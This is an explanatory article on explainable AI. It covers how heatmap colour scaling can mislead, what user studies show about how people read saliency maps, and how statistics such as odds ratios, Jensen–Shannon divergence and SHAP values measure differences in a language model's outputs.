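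Heatmap colours mean different things in different papers. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* describes red as the usual colour for features that raise the output. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) uses green for positive scores and red for negative ones. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps. A likely reason is that occlusion maps often plot the probability that remains after covering a region, so the most important regions have the lowest values.

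### A four-word example

A hypothetical text classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "Wonderful acting, slow start" is positive. An analyst removes each word in turn to score it, then prepares the scores for display. With only four words, the analyst doesn't need to cap extreme values.

| Word removed | New output | Drop in output | Absolute value | Divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
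| Wonderful | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| acting | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| slow | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| start | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

On a scale from white to red, "Wonderful" becomes fully red, "acting" pale red and "slow" very faintly red, while "start" stays white. The faint red on "slow" is misleading, because that word lowered the output.

Suppose that removing each word of a second review in turn lowers its output by 0.030, 0.005, −0.002 and 0.000. These drops are ten times smaller than the first review's, but dividing their sizes by the largest again gives 1.00, 0.17, 0.07 and 0. The two reviews therefore get identical colours, even though removing one word takes away a third of the probability in the first and no single word makes much difference in the second.

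The same problem arises with real images. Tětková and colleagues trained networks to detect disease and damage in barley grains and compared many kinds of heatmap. They warn that when each map has its own scale, the strongest pixel in every map gets the same shade, even if the underlying scores differ drastically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a model detects a chosen concept, compared images with and without the concept. Scaling each map separately made the concept appear much more strongly in the images that lacked it.

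Scaling each map separately can still be reasonable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods, removes the signs and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so that its tests compare where the methods place importance rather than their arbitrary units. But two such maps can mislead readers who assume that equal colours mean equal effects.

### What a different design could keep

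| Information | How a heatmap can lose it | A design that could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Division by the largest score | A colour bar marked in percentage points |
| Overall size | Division by the largest score | The same scale for every map |
| Sign | Absolute values, or ReLU in Grad-CAM | Two colours, with white for zero |
| Baseline | The colours show only the result of the comparison | A caption, or the altered input beside the map |
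| Uncertainty | The map shows one run or one average | A second map of how much the scores vary |
| Interactions between features | Each feature gets a single score | A grid with a score for each pair of features |

A fixed scale would be the simplest improvement to the heatmaps of the two reviews. If full red always meant a drop of 0.30 or more, the strongest word in the second review would have an intensity of 0.10 instead of 1.00. Tětková and colleagues similarly divide all the maps from one method by the 99th percentile of their combined scores. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) warns that separately scaled maps are not directly comparable, and shows some of its maps again on a common scale. However, maps with small scores look almost blank on a shared scale. That may disappoint a reader who wants a reason, but it correctly shows that no single feature had much effect.

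Software can easily show whether a score is positive or negative. Captum, a library for explaining models, lets developers display positive scores, negative scores, absolute values or all scores. The default color scale in Zennit's *Visualizing Results* runs from blue through white to red, so "slow" would appear faintly blue. Neither library can restore the negative scores that Grad-CAM removes before display.

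A heatmap's colours cannot show the baseline, because the baseline is what the input is compared with. An analyst could instead show the grey square, or print the review with the word missing. Other settings are worth showing too. LIME, for example, divides an image into segments before scoring them, and Tětková and colleagues show that changing only the segmentation produces a different LIME heatmap for the same grain and model.

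Averaging hides uncertainty. A pixel that scores 0.5 on all 50 of SmoothGrad's copies has the same average as one that scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the other half. A second map could show the difference, but readers would then have two pictures to interpret.

Interactions between inputs are the hardest information to keep in a heatmap. In "the movie is not that bad", an example from Bodria and colleagues, the effect of "not" depends on "bad". Shading both words shows that each matters, but not that one reverses the other. Four words make six pairs, which would fit in a small grid. The 196 cells of a Grad-CAM map make 19,110 pairs, too many to take in at a glance.

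### Why people can read the picture quickly

A reader uses a heatmap to find the highest scores and see which parts of the input they belong to. Colour helps the reader find those scores. In experiments on visual search, people find one red item among green ones in about the same time however many green items there are, as long as the colours are clearly different. A bright patch on a dark map stands out in the same way.

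A heatmap places each score on the part of the photograph it describes, such as the dog's face, so the reader does not have to match rows in a table with regions of the photograph. Printed as numbers, a Grad-CAM map would need 196 entries and a key to their locations.

People can also order patches by brightness without a legend, but they would have to learn an order for purple, green and orange. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) uses the order of brightness in a colour scale that runs from dark through red to bright yellow, like heated metal.

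The study tested how 90 people read three kinds of picture: a heatmap, a set of contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a mask that showed only the pixels above a cut-off. Each person saw only one kind. In each of 60 rounds, they saw nine versions of the same picture with different settings and selected those that matched the outlined object well.

When a map overlapped poorly with the object, the kind of picture made little difference to whether people accepted it. As the overlap improved, people accepted more heatmaps and contours than masks. For every 0.1 increase in overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, they accepted about 0.8 more heatmaps out of nine but only 0.4 more masks. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear and appeared to ignore the dimmer areas around it, while another accepted only three masks of the same bear. People therefore seemed to treat dim areas as less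 important, a distinction that a mask cannot show.

Participants also rated contours as more mentally demanding than heatmaps, at 5.6 against 5.0 on average, though the margins of error overlapped. The study offers only indirect evidence that heatmaps need little teaching, because everyone received instructions and had to pass a short test first. Participants judged only whether the highlighted area matched an object, so the study did not test whether they could work out from the map what the model would do.

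The rule that brighter means more important has exceptions too. Other experiments with coloured data maps found that people tend to read darker colours as higher values when the background is white. The "jet" scale breaks the rule on any background, because its brightest colours are in the middle and it shows the highest scores in dark red. Readers of a jet heatmap have to rely on the convention that warm colours mean high values.

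Colour is also much better at showing where the highest score is than how high it is. In research on graphs, shades of colour have long ranked among the least accurate ways to display an amount. A reader of the shaded review will spot "Wonderful" immediately but will hardly be able to tell from the shading that it has six times the effect of "acting".

### Why this label, or why not another?

A heatmap with a clear scale can still answer a different question from the one its reader has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) classifies heatmaps by the question they answer. It distinguishes questions about the evidence for one label ("Why husky?") from questions about what separates two labels ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Miller would call the shih-tzu the foil. The classification also separates questions about a specific label from questions about a group,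 such as "Why dog?"

Suppose covering a dog's nose lowers the model's scores for "husky" and "shih-tzu" by 3 points each, while covering its blue eyes lowers only the husky score, by 2 points. A map for "Why husky?" is brightest on the nose. A map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" is blank on the nose, which supports both labels equally, and brightest on the eyes, which support only "husky". Without a caption, a reader could easily mistake one map for the other.

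Many existing methods can answer the second question after a small change. Instead of explaining the score f_A for label A, the developer explains the difference

f_A − f_B,

where f_B is the score for the alternative. For "Why a sports car and not any other car?", the developer subtracts the scores of all the other cars. Elisha and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM in this way and left out the final ReLU, because areas that favour the alternative are informative in a comparison.

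They also developed tests of faithfulness for these maps, which black out the most highlighted tenth of an image, then two tenths, and so on up to nine tenths, and track how the probabilities of the competing labels change. Across several methods and models, maps for groups scored higher than maps meant to separate similar labels, and the researchers concluded that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups. But each kind of question has its own scoring formula, so the formulas may account for part of the gap.

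Elisha and colleagues tested the maps on models, not readers, so their work does not show that people understand a map better when it matches their question. They leave text to future research. If "positive" and "negative" are the only labels for the film review, explaining the difference between them would produce the same colours as explaining one of them. Their probabilities add up to 1, so any drop in one is an equal rise in the other. Explaining the difference therefore doubles every score, and dividing by the largest score cancels the doubling. With "neutral" as a third label, the word that best separates "positive" from "neutral" might not be the one that best separates "positive" from "negative".

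## What do non-experts understand from a heatmap?

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether non-experts think a more deeply coloured word had more influence on the model's output.

### Reading importance from colour

Fifty crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, each read 150 short sentences from online reviews. The words were shaded in different strengths of red, supposedly by an AI system that judged the sentiment of reviews. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the system. This produced 7,500 ratings.

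No model had produced the colours. The researchers gave each word a random strength of red, redrawn for each participant. A real sentiment classifier would probably give "amazing" a high score, and most readers would also think it important. If participants then rated it highly, nobody could tell whether they had read the colour or followed their own opinion. With random colours, "amazing" or a full stop is as likely to be pale as deep red. Schuff and colleagues add that a model's reasoning may make no sense to a person, so people must be able to understand a heatmap even when its colours look absurd.

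The researchers also had no correct ratings to compare the answers with, because no rule determines whether a medium red deserves a 4 or a 5. They used a statistical model that estimates the separate effects of colour, word length and other properties on the ratings, and allows for people who give high ratings in general. If words of the same shade consistently receive different ratings, something other than the colour must be influencing readers.

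Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants understood the basic idea. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, and then fell. The rise probably occurred because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words in long sentences received lower ratings, and all ratings rose gradually during the experiment.

Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colours alone could explain. They seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important.

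Participants also judged each word by comparing its colour with those around it. One participant counted four shades of red in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. A word's rating can therefore change when only the colours around it change. Putting all heatmaps on the same scale may not fully prevent this, because readers may still treat the darkest of several pale words as important.

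Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system. They then ran it in English with 60 new participants and scores from a real sentiment model.

| Property that affected ratings | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
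| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Position in the experiment | yes | yes | no |
| Rank among the sentence's colours | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |

Word length was the only irrelevant property that affected ratings in all three experiments. It is unclear why the last column shows no effect of meaning. Readers may rely on their own opinions mainly when the colours look absurd. But a real model also tends to give emotional words higher scores, which makes the effects of meaning and score hard to separate, and that experiment had only 3,000 ratings of ordinary heatmaps.

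The last experiment also tested two alternatives to the ordinary heatmap. One was a bar chart that gave every word the same space, whatever its length, and used a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained, including people's habit of comparing each word with its neighbours, which the researchers had expected the fixed scale to reduce.

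The other alternative adjusted the colours to cancel the errors found in the first experiment, for instance by darkening short words. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time, but word length still distorted them in a different way.

### Predicting what the model will do

A person can read a heatmap's colours correctly and still not know how the model will behave. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler et al., 2020) reports an early test of this with 64 people. The participants had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning, so the general public might do worse.

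Participants had to predict whether an image classifier would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs and saw whether the classifier had been right about them. Half the participants also saw a heatmap beside each of the 12 examples. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they were making a prediction about, because the study tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a new case. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct prediction.

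Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not. If heatmaps had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 4.5 percent of the time. The gap amounts to less than one additional correct prediction per 14 photographs.

The result looks even weaker given that the classifier was wrong about eight of the 14 photographs, so always predicting a mistake would have scored 57 percent. Participants did not know this, and they expected the classifier to be right in about two thirds of cases. Across all groups, they predicted 79 percent of its correct detections but only 47 percent of its false alarms and 37 percent of the animals it missed. The experiment could not establish whether heatmaps helped participants predict mistakes in particular.

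Results on missed animals may be poor partly because their heatmaps are nearly empty. A heatmap can mark the ears that support the label "cat", but when the classifier misses a cat, there may be little evidence to mark. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that the colours do not show how far the score would fall if a feature were absent. Readers need a rough idea of this output difference to predict what the classifier will do with a new image.

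The classifier is from an earlier period of AI, and the researchers deliberately kept it below the best performance of its time so that it would make mistakes. A current model would rarely confuse these animals. The study is still useful because it found that readers overestimated the system and learned little about its mistakes from examples.

### Which kind of heatmap works best?

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in an experiment with 166 people, each of whom saw only one kind of heatmap. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three photographs from one category with their heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier got that category right, and predicted which of six other photographs it would label correctly. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers also ran seven mathematical tests on the heatmaps, without participants.

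| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmap, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error when estimating accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical tests with the best result | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The differences in satisfaction and trust were small enough to be chance. People with Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy better than the LIME and guided backpropagation groups. They also made fewer wrong predictions than both groups, but only the difference from the LIME group was statistically reliable. Guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would pick a method that helped people less than Grad-CAM in estimating accuracy. Satisfaction ratings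 would give the developer no reason to prefer any of the three.

Even the tests of faithfulness ranked the methods differently. Guided backpropagation came first on a test that blacks out the most highlighted pixels, but last on one that adds those pixels back to a blurred photograph. Heatmaps that change more after a tiny change to the photograph normally count as less reliable, but with Grad-CAM and LIME, people estimated accuracy better when the maps changed more.

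Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from its presentation. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas the LIME maps showed the photograph only faintly and the guided backpropagation maps left it out. All participants could see the original photograph above the heatmap, but only the Grad-CAM group could look at the colours and the object in one place. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether any of the three was better than no heatmap.

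The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had some experience with saliency maps. After reading instructions, passing a short test and completing two practice rounds, 96 percent agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. The participants then got more than a third of their predictions wrong, compared with the roughly half they would have got wrong by guessing. Kares and colleagues expect that laypeople might do worse.

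### Do explanations improve decisions?

A doctor who receives AI advice has to make the right diagnosis, and an explanation might help by showing when to accept the AI output. Like most people who receive AI advice, the doctor does not need to predict the model's output. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 studies of this kind of decision. It covers several types of explanation, including heatmaps, and leaves out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output.

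Because the studies used different tasks, Haag converted each result to a common scale:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. An effect size of 1 means the average person with explanations scored one standard deviation higher than the average person in the comparison group.

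| Comparison | Participants | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The standard deviation in the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues was about 11 percentage points. With that much variation, an effect of 0.52 would mean about six more correct decisions in every 100, and an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more.

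The comparison with no help doesn't show how much an explanation contributes, because participants who received an explanation also received the AI's answer. If the AI is more accurate than they are, they can improve by copying its answer without reading the explanation. Only the comparison with AI advice alone isolates the explanation's effect. For a hospital that already shows its radiologists the AI's diagnosis, 0.52 would be a poor estimate of the benefit of adding heatmaps.

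One extra correct decision in 100 could still be worthwhile in a programme that screens thousands of people, provided the explanation did no harm. But the true gain may be smaller. Haag assessed each study for weaknesses in design and reporting, such as missing information about how participants were assigned to groups. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The low-risk studies therefore do not establish any gain over AI advice alone.

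Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 over AI advice alone, but this was not reliably different from the effects of other types of explanation. Haag does not give a separate figure for heatmaps. The analysis measured only whether people chose the correct answer, so it does not show whether a refused loan applicant would understand a heatmap well enough to contest the refusal.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of image heatmaps, most of them with laypeople. Of these, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps improved performance in at least one respect in 26 studies, made no difference in 33 and made performance worse in 14. These total more than 47 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another.

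Such counts do not show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance. They do show that we can't assume a heatmap will help, or even that it will do no harm. Müller describes several experiments in which heatmaps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one study of medical images, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Heatmaps can also slow people down.

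In another experiment that Müller describes, people estimated the ages of faces with the help of an AI, and distorting the heatmaps made no difference to their accuracy. The participants probably already knew where to look on a face. They struggled to turn wrinkles into an age, and highlighting the wrinkles could not help with that.

### Showing where but not what

*Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) argues that this weakness makes heatmaps of little value to people unfamiliar with deep learning. The researchers looked at how experts explain pictures to each other and to beginners. Bird guides and medical journals use arrows with labels. A birdwatcher they interviewed circled a bird's bill and said it was slightly thicker than a warbler's. A heatmap could have highlighted the bill, but not shown that its thickness was the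 clue.

Two experiments support the argument. In the first, 21 expert birdwatchers used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate different ways of marking a photograph. When asked whether they would recommend the explanation to help identify the bird, they gave labelled arrows a median of 6.5 and Grad-CAM heatmaps a median of 2. They strongly preferred the arrows, but their ratings don't show that arrows teach people more.

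The second experiment measured how quickly 336 students who were not expert birdwatchers learned to tell apart three pairs of similar species. After each guess, they saw the correct answer, either alone, with a heatmap or with labelled arrows. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand to highlight exactly the features the arrows pointed to. Students with heatmaps needed about as many attempts to reach nine correct answers out of ten as students who saw only the answer, while those with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer. Since the heatmaps marked the right places, the words on the arrows are the most likely reason for the difference.

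Müller's review lists apparently conflicting evidence from two studies in which heatmaps did help people learn to distinguish similar categories. The review excluded hand-drawn heatmaps, so it would not have counted the bird experiment. One of the two studies also compared the heatmaps with randomly chosen parts of the picture, an easier baseline to beat than the correct answer alone.

The bird experiment may not test explanations of AI at all, because the students learned about birds rather than about a model. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs, with different random starting values, and found that each relied on only one of the two marks that birdwatchers use for a species. They would tell users about both marks, which would help someone identify the bird but would not accurately describe how either network worked. A person who wants to contest an AI output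 needs to know which mark the network used, even if an expert would have used another.

Labels can be faithful, however, because someone could add words to a heatmap without adding marks that the model ignored. Users have asked for this. In *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, Schoop, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed professional designers a system that predicts whether people will think they can tap an item on a phone screen. A heatmap marked the parts of the screen that had influenced the prediction. Of the 13 designers who gave written comments, two called the heatmap useful, while four found it confusing or wanted better instructions. Some also wanted to know why the marked areas mattered. The group was too small to show how common these reactions are, but the comments show that even people who work with images for a living can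 find a heatmap confusing.

### Tasks that suit a heatmap

Heatmaps work better when the reader's question is about location. In a standard example from the work that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so that it learned to recognise the snow. Alqaraawi and colleagues recount that participants rightly trusted this classifier less after seeing explanations of its outputs. Anyone can see that highlighted snow is not part of a wolf, so the explanation did not need words.

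Müller found that heatmaps helped most consistently in tasks where people had to detect that a model relied on something it should ignore. In some of the experiments, participants decided whether to recommend a model for sale. Those who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the biased model completely. Heatmaps were less useful for other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, which do not make the model rely on an unexpected part of the image. Pazzani and colleagues accept that heatmaps help developers, and perhaps auditors, to find models that rely on irrelevant parts of an image.

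In three experiments that Müller discusses, people had to predict a classifier's output. Heatmaps helped them when the classifier had a bias and when it used a visible detail to distinguish two kinds of leaf. They did not help when it confused two similar species of fox, probably because the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

The participants in the cat and horse experiment also listed features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. Among people who saw heatmaps, 84 percent of the listed features were ones that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 55 percent among people who did not. People can evidently learn from a heatmap which parts of a picture a model responds to, even if they cannot predict what it will do next.

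People who saw heatmaps also mentioned the background and colour less often. This could be a problem, because a classifier may well be sensitive to lighting or contrast, which a heatmap cannot assign to any one part of the picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether the heatmaps had drawn attention away from such causes. They suggest adding a measure of how strongly a feature affects the label across many pictures, such as how much the presence of a nose matters to "cat".

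Other researchers have combined heatmaps with information about what the model detected in the highlighted area, such as similar pictures from its training data. In every study of this approach that Müller reviewed, people did better with the combination than with a heatmap alone. Müller cautions that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so a neutral comparison might find a smaller advantage.

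## Which statistics measure a difference between outputs, and what does each one say?

A heatmap shows where a feature is, but not how much the output would change without it. A statistic can measure that change. This is harder for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, than it was for the bank, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word and usually picks one at random, choosing more likely words more often.

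Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, measured how much a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, then asked the same questions again several days later in separate conversations. Physicians compared each pair of answers and ignored differences that would not change what a patient did. By that standard, the answers agreed in 94.0 percent of pairs from ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3 percent from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7 percent from Grok 4.1. In nine of the 450 pairs, the answers contradicted each other. The companies may have changed their systems between the two rounds, so random word choice may not account for every difference.

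Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the word "severe" affects a health chatbot's advice. The analyst sends the chatbot a description of a headache 100 times with the word and 100 times without it. The chatbot says "see a doctor" in 60 answers when the description includes "severe" and in 45 when it doesn't.

Comparing one answer of each kind would have told the analyst almost nothing. If the true probabilities are 60 and 45 percent, the advice in such a pair differs 51 percent of the time:

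0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51.

But two answers to the same prompt, with "severe" in both, differ almost as often:

2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48.

A single pair can even point the wrong way. In 18 percent of pairs, only the answer without "severe" would recommend a doctor.

### Percentage points, odds and log-odds

The simplest measure is the difference between the two shares, 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. This is like the output difference in the bank example, except that it compares shares of many answers instead of single outputs.

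Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. With "severe", the odds that an answer advises seeing a doctor are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, or three answers with that advice for every two without it. Without the word, the odds are 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.82 ≈ 1.83, so the word multiplies the odds by 1.83. It multiplies the probability by only 0.60/0.45 ≈ 1.33.

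Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0.41 with "severe" and −0.20 without it, a difference of 0.61. Zero would mean the word had no effect, and a negative difference would mean it made the advice rarer.

Statisticians use log-odds because they have no upper or lower limit. A model can therefore add up the effects of many features without producing an impossible result, such as adding 15 points to a probability of 90 percent and getting 105 percent. But the same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in percentage points. An increase of 0.61 raises a probability of 45 percent to 60 percent, but it raises 2 percent only to 3.6 percent and 90 percent only to about 94 percent.

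Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, show how different these measures can look for a real chatbot. They gave OpenAI's consumer health tool medical cases, some with a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were both reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 answers (3.3 percent) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3 percent) with one, a rise of 10 percentage points.

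The odds ratio from these counts is about 4.5, but the published one is 11.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Both can be correct, because the published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the medical cases. Answers shift much more easily in some cases than in others, and pooling such cases, as the counts do, usually brings the odds ratio closer to 1. A reader who saw only "11.7" could not work out that 87 percent of the answers with a misleading remark did not shift.

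### Distances between two sets of answers

A statistical distance is a single number that measures how far apart two sets of outputs are. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which way the outputs changed. The distances below would be the same if "severe" had lowered the share from 60 to 45 percent.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work means the share of answers moved multiplied by how far they move. If "see a doctor" counts as 1 and any other advice as 0, the analyst has to move 15 percent of the answers by one step, so the distance is 0.15. For outputs on a numerical scale, the general formula is

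W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each set with a value of x or less. Between 0 and 1, those shares are 0.40 with "severe" and 0.55 without it. The gap of 0.15 extends over a length of 1, which again gives 0.15.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set with the average of the two. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

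KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) ln[P(k)/M(k)], which adds up one term for each possible answer k. Here M is 0.525 for "see a doctor" and 0.475 for other advice, so

KL(P, M) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.525) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.475) ≈ 0.0114.

The same calculation for Q gives 0.0113, and the average of the two is about 0.011. This average is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, when the sets have no answers in common. Some software uses logarithms to base 2, which changes the maximum to 1 and the result here to 0.016, so readers need to know the base to interpret a published value.

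The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a single answer reveals about which prompt produced it. In this example, one answer reveals very little. Someone who saw it and had to guess whether the prompt contained "severe" would be right at most 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin.

Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how different the answers are. Suppose the chatbot always advises either staying at home or going to the emergency department, and "severe" raises the share of emergency advice from 45 to 60 percent. If staying at home counts as 0, seeing a doctor as 1 and the emergency department as 2, the Wasserstein distance doubles to 0.30, because the answers that change move two steps instead of one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is still 0.011. However, the analyst has to choose the size of the steps, and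 a doctor might score the emergency department much higher than 2.

### Effect size and p-value

All the measures so far are effect sizes, which describe how large a difference is. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. A common way to find it is to divide the difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = 0.15 / √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2/100) ≈ 2.12.

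If "severe" had no effect, z would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives a p-value just under 0.05. Researchers often call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

If the analyst collected 1,000 answers to each prompt and the shares stayed the same, only the p-value would change.

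| Measure | 100 answers per prompt | 1,000 answers per prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares | +15 points | +15 points | How many more answers in 100 recommend a doctor |
| Odds ratio | 1.83 | 1.83 | The factor by which the odds change |
| Log-odds difference | +0.61 | +0.61 | The same change on a scale where effects can add up |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.15 | 0.15 | What share of the answers must move, and how far |
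| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.011 | 0.011 | How much one answer reveals about the prompt |
| P-value | 0.03 | far below 0.001 | How often chance alone would produce a difference this large |

The same 15-point difference would give a p-value of about 0.34 with only 20 answers per prompt. A confidence interval shows both the size of the difference and its uncertainty. For this difference, the interval runs from about 1 to 29 points with 100 answers per prompt, and from about 11 to 19 points with 1,000.

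With enough answers, even a change that nobody cares about becomes statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small language model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked an equivalent question about "R.A. Fisher". Out of 168,700 answers to each version, 87.0 percent were "Yes" for one and 94.8 percent for the other, with a p-value close to zero. They call this difference statistically significant but not operationally significant, because the user regards the two questions as the same.

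The effect is not tiny, though. It is about half as large as the effect of "severe" in percentage points, but its odds ratio is larger, at about 2.7, because the shares are close to 100 percent. The effect is unimportant because the edit is trivial, and neither a p-value nor an effect size measures that. Acharyya and colleagues therefore propose comparing a new question with several harmless rewordings of the original and counting only the distance to the nearest one.

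Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found the same problem in tests for bias. They gave a language model 919 medical exam questions and changed the patient's gender in each. The model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of cases, a figure called the flip rate. When they only reworded a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1 percent. The difference between these rates could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9 percent flip rate alone is not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

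They then repeated an earlier test of whether gender and writing style affect medical advice, this time comparing the effects with those of rewordings that changed about the same proportion of the text. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed an effect beyond that of rewording, and all five involved adding expressive language to prompts for the smaller of two models. However, the test could have missed real effects, because it used only 100 medical cases and some rewordings may have changed the meaning.

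The chatbot analyst should therefore also reword another part of the prompt without changing its meaning, such as by changing "since Monday" to "that began on Monday". If that also moves the share by 15 points, the analyst has little reason to attribute the first shift to the meaning of "severe".

Yang and colleagues did find a gender effect elsewhere, but its apparent size depended on the measure. They asked another model whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The gender change raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points more than rewording did, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 0.005 more, though the p-value for the divergence was below one in a million.

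These results are consistent because the model was already nearly certain about most biographies. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds would lower a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent, but it barely changes one of 99.999 percent. The log-odds show a consistent tilt that could matter for borderline biographies. Someone who looked only at the flip rate might miss it and conclude that the model was practically unbiased.

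### SHAP values

The effect of a word can depend on the other words in the prompt. Suppose the prompt with "severe" also mentions a fever, and the analyst tests the prompt with both, with each one alone, and with neither.

| Words in the prompt | Answers recommending a doctor |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| "severe" only | 40% |
| "fever" only | 45% |
| Both | 60% |

Adding "severe" raises the share by 15 points if "fever" is already there, but by only 10 points if it is not. The SHAP value of "severe" is the average of these output differences:

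½ × (60 − 45) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 12.5 points.

For "fever" the calculation is ½ × (60 − 40) + ½ × (45 − 30) = 17.5 points. The two values add up to 30 points, which is the difference between the prompt with both words and the prompt with neither. SHAP values always add up this way, so they divide the whole effect among the features.

The general formula for n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

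The sum covers every possible group S of the other features, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take their baseline values. The bracket on the right is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction is the weight given to that change, and the exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The weight equals the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, both weights are ½.

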